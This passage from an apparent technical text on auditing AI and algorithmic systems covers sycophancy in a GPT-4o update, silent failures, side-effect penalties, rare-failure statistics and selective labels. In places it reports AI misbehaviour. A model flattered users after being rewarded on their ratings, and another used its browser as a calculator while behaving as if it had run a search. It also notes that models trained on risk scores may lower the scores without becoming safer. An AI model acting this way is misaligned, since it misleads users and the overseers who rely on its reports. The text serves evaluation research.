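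OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this a primary focus.

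This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The account doesn't report how much more sycophantic the model became. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If the A/B test was brief, it would have had trouble detecting such changes.

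Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to identify the resulting harms and compare OpenAI's statements with its actions. It came out in July, after the company had restored the old version, and was prompted by journalist Kashmir Hill's article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

### How often monitoring misses a failure

Evaluation blindness occurs when a system is failing while every measure in use stays within its normal range. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to count such cases. Bajaj collected 36 public incidents from sources such as court documents, regulators' reports and the press, and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent. No alert fired in these cases, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

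| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

The evaluation failures are silent by definition, since they are cases where the measurement itself broke down. Of the other 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent. Even if all 36 incidents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of silent failures would run from about 37% to 68%.

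The sample isn't random. Harmful failures are more likely to reach a court or regulator, and failures that nobody has discovered can't appear. An alert that led to a quick repair may never have become public, so the true share could be higher or lower. Some cases also fit the subject only loosely. Bajaj presents the collection as failures of language models, but the sources include the inquiry into Horizon, an accounting system that the UK Post Office had used since 1999.

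Bajaj also wrote 14 composite incidents based on patterns in companies' failures. The paper's abstract describes all 50 incidents as real, but its main text excludes the composites from the 53%. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer sorted 20 incidents into the same types as Bajaj did, but received only the type definitions, so their agreement is not evidence about which failures were silent.

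The paper's distinction between structural and incidental blindness is more useful to an auditor than the percentage. Blindness is incidental if the organisation could detect the failure with signals it already has, and structural if no use of those signals would reveal it. The parcel firm's blindness to repairs is incidental, and its blindness to fatigue is structural.

Hospitals have a similar problem with missed diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these rates from experience. The model was supposed to predict sepsis, so it is easier to audit than a system whose objective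 leaves out the outcome in question.

### Side effects that nobody listed

All of these measurements start with a named outcome. Some researchers have tried to measure side effects in general, by asking how an agent's actions change what is possible afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the current state of the world, $s_t$, with a baseline state, $b_t$, that represents what the world would have been like otherwise:

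$$d(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states, and $\rho(x, s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. It equals 1 if the agent is already at $s$, falls with each extra step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability. Training subtracts a multiple of it from the agent's reward.

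Suppose a van is either at the depot or at a customer's door, and its suspension is either sound or broken, which makes four states. The agent can drive between the two places by a smooth road or by a rough one that breaks the suspension, and can't repair it. Each step multiplies reachability by 0.9. In the baseline, the van stays at the depot with its suspension sound.

If the agent takes the rough road, it can no longer reach either state with a sound suspension. Those states had reachabilities of 1 and 0.9 from the baseline, so the penalty is $(1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475$. If it takes the smooth road, it can still reach every state, but two are slightly further away than they were from the baseline. The penalty is then $(0.1 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0475$, a tenth as much. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to protect the suspension even though its objective doesn't include repairs.

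The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If an auditor uses the world as it was at the start, the agent is penalised for changes that other people make. For example, a customer who opens a parcel permanently breaks its original seal, so the agent could reduce its penalty by preventing customers from opening parcels.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This avoids the objection about the growing tree, which would have grown anyway. But the customer has no parcel in that world, so once the agent has collected its reward for a delivery, it could lower the penalty by taking the parcel back.

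Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its earlier work. However, this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent releases the brake of a van on a slope, doing nothing at the next step also lets the van roll, so a comparison at that step shows no harm. The calculation has to predict the crash at the step when the agent releases the brake.

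Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, replaces the states with a set of other goals. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could pursue that goal after the proposed action and after doing nothing. It adds up the differences, counting gains as well as losses, so the agent is also penalised for gaining abilities that its task doesn't require, such as control of the whole fleet.

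Both methods began in small simulated grids, where a program can represent everything that happens. A town has far too many states to calculate reachability exactly, so the agent would have to estimate it, and its estimates could contain the same omissions as its forecasts. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a route planner. If all the vans stayed at the depot, customers would not get their medicines.

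A more basic difficulty for an auditor is that the penalty covers only what the state description includes. In the example, the state included the suspension because somebody thought of it. If the state contains only the positions of vans and parcels, neither method gives any weight to fatigue.

Even if the state included fatigue, relative reachability might give it little weight, because a tired driver usually recovers after a night's sleep. An accident is permanent, but it would count only if the calculation predicted it. Since the average gives every state equal weight, a permanent scratch might count as much as an injury. The agent's designers would have to list the changes that matter, which they had hoped to avoid.

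The idea is still useful for finding outcomes to measure. An auditor can ask drivers and residents what they can no longer do or reverse since the program began. She can then measure each outcome they name in the usual way.

### When the new outcome joins the objective

Once the auditor has found an ignored outcome, the firm may want to add it to the objective. In the health study, adding illness to the label removed most of the measured gap. But the new measure is also a proxy, and a system that optimises for it may raise it without improving the outcome itself.

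Suppose the parcel firm rewards the program when drivers do well on the end-of-shift reaction test. The program could learn to put the easiest stops last, so that drivers recover a little before the test. The results would improve, but drivers would still be just as exhausted in mid-afternoon.

Counts of chronic conditions might have a similar problem. If a programme allocated places by these counts, clinics would have a reason to record more diagnoses. Patients who rarely see a doctor could then lose places to patients with more complete records.

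The GPT-4o episode shows that adding a measure can also weaken the ones already there. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down is often useful, since it usually means that something went wrong. It believes, however, that the changes in the update, including the new reward based on these ratings, reduced the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account gives no figures, but a simple example shows how this could happen:

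| Reply | Main reward | User rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the user rating has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the flattering reply scores higher when

$$0.6(1 - w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 - w) + 0.5w,$$

which means when $w$ is above one third. A small weight changes nothing here, and a slightly larger one reverses which reply training encourages. OpenAI reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them separately was not enough.

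Bajaj points out that training raises the reward even if quality falls, so the reward alone can't show whether quality has fallen. The auditor therefore needs at least one measure that stays out of the objective. If the firm adds the end-of-shift test to the objective, she could give some drivers the same test at random times during the day and keep the results from the program. She should also keep looking for other omissions, because the objective is still incomplete and the incomplete-objective theorem can still apply to whatever it leaves out.

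A measure kept out of training can still give biased results if a company uses it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot that are all equally sycophantic, and its test for sycophancy has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the version with the best result will look, on average, about 3 points less sycophantic than it is. The company can correct for this by retesting that version on new questions, provided it doesn't switch to another version when it dislikes the new result.

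## Estimating how much the audit has not seen

Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 of a system's decisions and finds no failures. She can use statistics to infer something about the decisions she didn't check, but only if they resemble the ones she checked and she would have recognised a failure.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the share of all decisions that fail. If the auditor draws $n$ decisions independently, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. She looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

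$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean cases is $p \approx 3/n$. This result is called the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the system makes a million decisions a day, the audit can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, the auditor would need 30 million clean cases.

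The bound is much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 3,000 decisions concerned people over 80, and all 30 were fine, the failure rate for that group could still be about 10%.

The auditor also has to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and she restarts her count after every failure until she gets 3,000 clean cases in a row. Each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, so she has about a 64% chance of getting a result that looks like a clean audit within 20 attempts.

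### Kinds of case that have not come up

An auditor may also want to know how many future cases will be unlike anything she has examined. The probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is called the missing mass. The usual estimate comes from a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, was reporting work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among $n$ cases, the Good–Turing estimate is

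$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This works because $f_1/n$ is the share of cases whose kind appears only once in the sample, and each of these would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population, the estimate averages $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, while the missing mass averages $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The two averages differ by at most $1/n$.

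If 240 kinds of case each appear exactly once in an audit of 10,000 cases, an estimated 2.4% of all cases are of kinds that did not appear in the audit. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, that would be about 24,000 decisions a day.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

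$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the truth, whatever the population. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is 5.1 percentage points, so the missing mass could be as high as 7.5%. With a million cases, the margin falls to half a point. Small values remain difficult to estimate in relative terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can do this reliably for every population, however large the sample. If every kind in a sample of 10,000 appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, but a kind that makes up 0.03% of cases still had a 5% chance of not appearing.

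Missing mass isn't a failure rate. If all 10,000 cases passed a reliable check, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate across all cases, including those of unseen kinds. Good–Turing is more useful when the audit finds failures, because the auditor can count kinds of failure. If the 240 kinds in the example were all failures, she should expect about 2.4% of future cases to fail in a way she hasn't recorded.

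*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the auditor checks it, so she can keep testing until it is low enough. One of the paper's suggestions is to count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have dealt with it.

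Their method resembles a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 and bets before each case that it won't reveal a new kind of failure. To test whether the chance of a new kind is below $u$, he multiplies his money by $1+u$ when he wins and by $u$ when he loses. If the chance is $u$ or more, his money isn't expected to grow on any bet, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore reject $u$ if it does reach 20. Without any failures, this happens after $n$ cases when $(1+u)^n = 20$. For 3,000 cases, that gives $u \approx 0.1\%$, as in the rule of three.

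A single loss at these stakes nearly ruins the bettor, so Li and colleagues average over smaller stakes and later starting points. On recorded sessions of coding agents, their bounds were lower than those from a Good–Turing method, even when that method was not corrected for repeated checks.

### Blind-spot mass

A kind of case that appeared once or twice in the data may still be too rare for anyone to know how well the system handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count every kind with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

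$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of kind $x$ in use, and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears among $n$ cases. With $\tau = 1$, this is the missing mass.

At $\tau = 5$, the blind-spot mass was about 95% in both a dataset from wearable motion sensors and a set of hospital records. The sensor dataset had 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, which were divided finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The hospital data had 275 admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code.

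Although Pal and colleagues present this as a Good–Turing framework, they calculated the figures by treating each kind's share of the sample as its true probability. The 95% figure for the hospital data therefore means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that appeared in fewer than five admissions. This calculation always gives zero at $\tau = 1$, because an unseen kind has no share of the sample. A Good–Turing estimate would also count kinds with exactly $\tau$ examples, so at $\tau = 5$ it would be at least as high as the published figure.

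The result depends heavily on how finely the auditor divides cases into kinds. In a second sensor dataset, Pal and colleagues began with 14 activities. Adding tilt raised the number of kinds to 44, and adding intensity raised it to 78. Each step increased the blind-spot mass, although the recordings were the same. A different choice of kinds in either dataset could therefore have removed the agreement between the hospital and sensor figures, which Pal and colleagues regard as evidence of a general problem.

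*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example from sorting short pieces of text by the words they share. The rule for what counts as the same was so strict that nearly every piece was its own kind, and the Good–Turing estimate stayed near 1. The parcel firm would get a similar result if it sorted 10,000 deliveries by address, date and driver, because nearly every delivery would be unique. If it sorted them by district, it might find no kind that appears only once. A sensible rule is to put two cases in the same kind if a finding about one would probably apply to the other, but the auditor needs to understand the system to judge that.

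A high blind-spot mass doesn't show that a system performs badly. Pal and colleagues split its accuracy into two parts,

$$\text{Acc} = (1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{supported}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}},$$

and call the result a ceiling that coverage places on accuracy. But the equation sets no ceiling unless the system does badly on rare kinds, and many systems generalise well from common cases to rare ones. The split is still useful for deciding where to collect more data. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each kind by the harm a mistake would do. In their example with $\tau = 150$, forward falls have 122 recordings and the highest weight, so they contribute more to the total than climbing stairs, which has 134.

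### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

The rule of three uses only the fact that a case passed. With language models, an auditor can often learn how close it came to failing. Because a model's answers vary, a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

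1. They estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs or by sampling many answers.
2. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. They extend the line to queries rarer than any in the test.

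Suppose the line passes through the first two rows of this table. The other rows are forecasts.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $\log(1/p)$ by the same factor, here two thirds. A developer who tested 1,000 queries might never see the behaviour, but could forecast that one of the next 100,000 queries would produce it about once in every 60 attempts.

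The main tests concerned requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

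These deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking a forecast at that scale would be too expensive. They also assume that the test queries come from the same population as the deployment queries.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two ways the forecast can fail even when the populations match. The line may bend beyond the range of the test, or the test may happen to lack a rare kind of query that causes the worst behaviour. For prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models to make the forecast more accurate, but warn that a model trained to lower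 its risk scores may do so without becoming safer.

Other methods make the rare behaviour more common, then correct the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, the auditor would need 30,000 answers without the behaviour just to bound its probability at that level.

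### When cases are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each case gives fresh evidence. Suppose the parcel firm's 3,000 routes come from 30 drivers with 100 routes each. If the program suits some drivers and not others, a driver's second route adds less information than a new driver's first. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

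where $m$ is the number of routes per driver and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures on two routes with the same driver. If $\rho = 0.2$, the 3,000 routes are worth about 144, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. If each driver's routes all succeed or all fail, they are worth only 30.

The same problem affects the second sensor dataset in the work on blind-spot mass. Its 1,533 recordings come from two people, and each five-second recording overlaps the next by half. Several recordings of the same few steps may make a kind of movement look well covered when the data contain only one example of it.

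### When the population changes

A bound estimated from July's routes applies to January's only if the two sets are similar. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well past use predicts future failures. The researchers, all at OpenAI, take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. They measure how often the new model misbehaves, then compare this with its behaviour in real use after release.

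Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the environment in which the released model ran, and changes in what users asked explained little of them. An auditor therefore needs to reproduce the system's tools and settings as well as collect realistic inputs.

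Outside auditors usually have no access to recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of OpenAI's own data, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so an auditor could expect larger errors for uses that have appeared since, such as agents that edit files.

Tests with artificial inputs may reveal little about ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts generated by a mathematical procedure. The estimates varied substantially depending on which model supplied the vocabulary for the prompts. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often users will see the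 behaviour.

### When the audit would not recognise a failure

All these methods need a check that decides whether a case has failed. If the check catches only a share $d$ of failures, $n$ clean results limit the rate of *detected* failures to $3/n$. The bound on the true rate is then

$$p \le \frac{3}{nd}.$$

The table gives the bound after 3,000 clean results. The second row uses the detection rate of the full method that Fox and colleagues tested for finding omissions in clinical notes.

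| Share of failures that the check catches | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 24.6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0% | None |

An auditor can estimate $d$ by planting failures and counting how many the check finds, but she can plant only failures she has thought of. OpenAI's study had the same problem. Its audit of GPT-5.4 in real use found no new kind of misbehaviour, in line with a prediction that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. The main evidence that the audit could have found a new kind is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

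For a blind spot, $d$ is zero. Suppose the parcel firm counts a route as a failure only if it runs more than half an hour late. If all 3,000 audited routes pass, late routes are probably rarer than one in 1,000, but every driver could have finished exhausted. Checking three million routes in the same way would lower the bound on late routes to one in a million but reveal nothing about fatigue.

Good–Turing has the same limitation because the auditor sorts cases by what the firm records. Without a record of stairs, a parcel for a fifth-floor flat counts as the same kind of case as one for the ground floor next door. Both would count as well covered under blind-spot mass if the street appears often enough. Forecasting doesn't help either, because calculating how close a route came to exhausting its driver requires some measure of exhaustion.

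These methods can therefore limit estimates of how often unseen cases occur, but not of outcomes the audit doesn't measure. Once the auditor measures fatigue, even a small sample helps. If she gives the reaction test after 300 independently chosen shifts and finds no dangerously slow drivers, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1% on the share of shifts that end with a driver in that condition, provided the test can detect it.

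## When the outcome cannot be observed

An auditor can give the reaction test to any driver who finishes a shift. Other outcomes are out of her reach, for one of four reasons:

1. *The decision hides the outcome.* If a dispatcher refuses to send a van out on an icy night, nobody learns whether it would have crashed.
2. *The outcome comes too late.* Carrying parcels upstairs may wear out a driver's back over ten years, and by then the firm will have replaced the program several times.
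3. *The firm records only a proxy.* It may count sick days but not illnesses.
4. *The people who judge the result see only part of it.* Customers rate a delivery by what happens at the door.

These four problems can remain just as large no matter how many records the auditor collects, whereas bounds on rare or unseen cases get tighter as the sample grows.

### What jailed defendants would have done

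Judges in New York City decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. At the time of the study, state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018) compares the judges' decisions with those of an algorithm trained to predict that risk.

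The records cover 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and went before a judge who decided whether to release them before trial. In the data analysed, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The records cannot show how many of the detained defendants would have missed one if they had been released.

Data have selective labels if they contain the outcome only for cases that received a certain decision. As *The Selective Labels Problem* points out, such cases are not a random sample of the population. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who never release young defendants with gang tattoos, when the data don't record tattoos. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would predict that young people in general are fairly safe to release. Its forecasts would also pass a residual test, because the auditor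 can compute residuals only for released defendants.

The researchers avoided part of the problem by starting with a question that the data could answer. The effect of the algorithm jailing somebody whom a judge released is known, because the records show whether that person went on to miss a court date, but the effect of it releasing somebody whom a judge jailed is not. So they took the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, and simulated jailing more of them in order of predicted risk.

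Lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse and period see similar defendants because a defendant's judge depends mostly on who is working that day. This makes it possible to compare stricter judges' decisions with jailing people in order of predicted risk. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of extra people in order of predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. All of those people would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only a third of the extra people the stricter judges jailed.

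The comparison would overstate the algorithm's performance if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data. To check, the researchers trained a model on defendants released by lenient judges and used it to predict the risk of those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had a special skill, these predictions would have been too low, but on average they were about right.

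Replacing the judges' ranking completely would also mean releasing some of the people they had jailed, so the researchers had to assume how those people would behave. They first assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The algorithm could then reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without more missed court dates. When they instead assumed the worst case, that everyone the most lenient judges would jail was certain to miss court, 58% of the reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained. The evidence that the algorithm could help is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of gain.

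### When the decision-maker has other goals

Kleinberg and colleagues also had to deal with omitted payoff bias. Judges may care about violent crime or racial equity as well as missed court dates, and a comparison based only on missed court dates leaves those other outcomes out entirely. This differs from the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is missing only for some cases.

The researchers checked the other outcomes they could think of. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court and releasing the lowest-risk first would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. Members of racial and ethnic minorities would have made up 90.1% of the people in jail, compared with 88.9% under the judges' decisions. A modified ranking could lower that share and still reduce both missed court dates and jailing.

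"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" studies bail because the law gives judges a narrow task in those decisions. In sentencing, judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody measures, so better predictions of reoffending would not show that an algorithm sentences people better. An auditor who compares a system with the people it replaces should therefore ask those people what else they were trying to achieve.

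### How dangerous were the refused trips?

Suppose the parcel firm received 1,000 requests for winter trips. A dispatcher refused 300 as too dangerous. The other 700 ran, with 35 accidents. The firm now wants a program that accepts every request, and the auditor wants to know what the accident rate would have been if all 1,000 trips had run.

The refused trips could have caused anywhere from 0 to 300 accidents, which would bring the total to between 35 and 335. The accident rate therefore lies between 3.5% and 33.5%. In general, let $\pi$ be the share of cases with a known outcome and $p_1$ the accident rate among them. The rate $p$ for all cases satisfies

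$$\pi p_1 \;\le\; p \;\le\; \pi p_1 + (1-\pi).$$

Deriving a range like this when the data cannot determine a single value is called partial identification. The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds from 1989 onwards.

The range is always $1-\pi$ wide, here 30 percentage points, because the dispatcher refused that share of trips. Having 100 times as many records from the same dispatcher would reduce the standard error of the 5% accident rate among completed trips from about 0.8 points to 0.08, but the range would still be 30 points wide.

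The worst case is extreme because it assumes that every refused trip would have crashed. If the auditor assumes instead that refused trips are between one and three times as risky as completed ones, their accident rate is between 5% and 15%. They would then have added 15 to 45 accidents, and the overall rate would be between 5% and 8%. The auditor has to get the figure of three from a source other than the records, such as drivers who know the roads.

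In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) uses a similar limit on the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the odds of an accident on refused trips can be up to three times higher *or lower* than on completed trips, the accident rate for refused trips is between 1.7% and 13.6%, and the overall rate is between 4.0% and 7.6%. The lower end allows for the possibility that the dispatcher refused some safe trips because he was short of staff.

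The auditor can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose the firm would reject the program if the overall accident rate were above 10%. The refused trips would have to cause more than 65 accidents for the firm to reject it. That is a rate of 21.7%, or 4.3 times the rate on completed trips. Drivers may find it easier to judge whether a factor of 4.3 is plausible than to suggest a factor themselves.

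In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) studied personal loans at a large Australian bank, where nobody knows whether the applicants who didn't get a loan would have repaid one. In an analysis that ignored this problem, a credit score appeared to be more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how much the applicants who didn't get loans would have to differ from those who did for this gap to disappear. They call the point at which a conclusion stops holding its "breakdown" level.

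### Learning from dispatchers who disagree

If several people make the decisions, some will allow cases that others refuse. Suppose two dispatchers each handled 500 of the parcel firm's requests, assigned at random.

| | Lenient dispatcher | Strict dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that ran | 450 | 250 |
| Accidents | 28 | 7 |
| Accidents as a share of requests | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Share of requests refused | 10% | 50% |
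| Possible accident rate if all trips had run | 5.6% to 15.6% | 1.4% to 51.4% |

Because the requests were assigned at random, the accident rate if every trip had run should be the same for both dispatchers, apart from sampling error. It must therefore lie in both ranges, between 5.6% and 15.6%. This is much narrower than the range for the whole firm, and it requires no assumption about how dangerous the refused trips were. It does require the assignment to be effectively random. If the lenient dispatcher works in the mornings, when the roads are icier, the two dispatchers' underlying accident rates may differ, and the auditor can't combine the ranges this way.

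Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive the tightest ranges for this kind of data. They also give a condition under which it yields a single value. For two dispatchers, this value is the difference in accidents per request divided by the difference in the share of trips they ran:

$$\frac{5.6\% - 1.4\%}{90\% - 50\%} = 10.5\%.$$

The condition is that no unrecorded feature affects both a trip's risk and how much the dispatchers disagree about running it. They call this type of assumption overly strong, and the example suggests why. If the overall accident rate were 10.5%, the trips that even the lenient dispatcher refused would have a rate of 49%. The 10.5% is more plausibly the rate for the trips on which the dispatchers disagree.

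Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They report that the correction removed discrimination from their algorithms and also made them more accurate. They define discrimination as treating people differently when they would have behaved the same way if released.

Differences between decision-makers don't help with cases they all refuse. If no dispatcher sends vans over a mountain pass in snow, the firm has no outcome data for that road in those conditions. Statistical corrections usually assume overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of receiving the decision that reveals its outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that this assumption can fail where experts are most confident.

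De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' judgment as the answer in such cases. A program would learn from recorded outcomes where experts differ, and from the experts' decisions where they agree. This works only if agreement indicates that the experts are right. Dispatchers who all learned the job from the same person may all wrongly believe the pass is dangerous, and the records would look the same as if they were right. The researchers acknowledge that observed data alone can't validate the assumption.

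### Choosing between two systems

An auditor may be able to tell which of two systems is better without knowing how good either one is. Suppose two programs, A and B, label trips as safe or dangerous, and A makes 30 fewer mistakes than B on the 700 completed trips. Each program could be wrong on anywhere from none to all of the 300 refused trips, so considering the programs separately doesn't show which is better.

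But suppose that A and B give the same label to 280 of the refused trips, so that they are either both right or both wrong on each one. B can catch up only on the other 20, so A makes at least 10 fewer mistakes overall, whatever would have happened on the refused trips. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives a general test of this kind, which also shows whether an auditor needs more outcomes before choosing.

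Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, compare an existing algorithm with every other algorithm that could use the same inputs. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar two groups' rates of favourable decisions are. Even without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, their method can sometimes show that the existing algorithm could be improved, and construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

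Their paper, a preliminary draft, also shows how to find the exact trade-off between accuracy and fairness under stronger assumptions. These are overlap and the assumption that cases with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes whether or not anybody observed them. For the parcel firm, the second assumption would mean that the dispatcher knew nothing relevant about a trip beyond what is in the records, so it would fail if the dispatcher looked out of the window before deciding.

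### Outcomes that arrive too late

If an outcome takes years to appear, an auditor can measure a surrogate outcome, something that appears earlier and predicts it. For injuries that drivers develop over ten years, she might ask them about back pain after three months.

A good predictor of an outcome can still be a bad surrogate for it, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. CAST compared the drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients whose extra beats the treatment had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved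 the surrogate.

The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in another way, probably by triggering more dangerous heart rhythms. Counting extra beats could not reveal this effect.

Let $A$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the final outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a valid surrogate should satisfy

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S).$$

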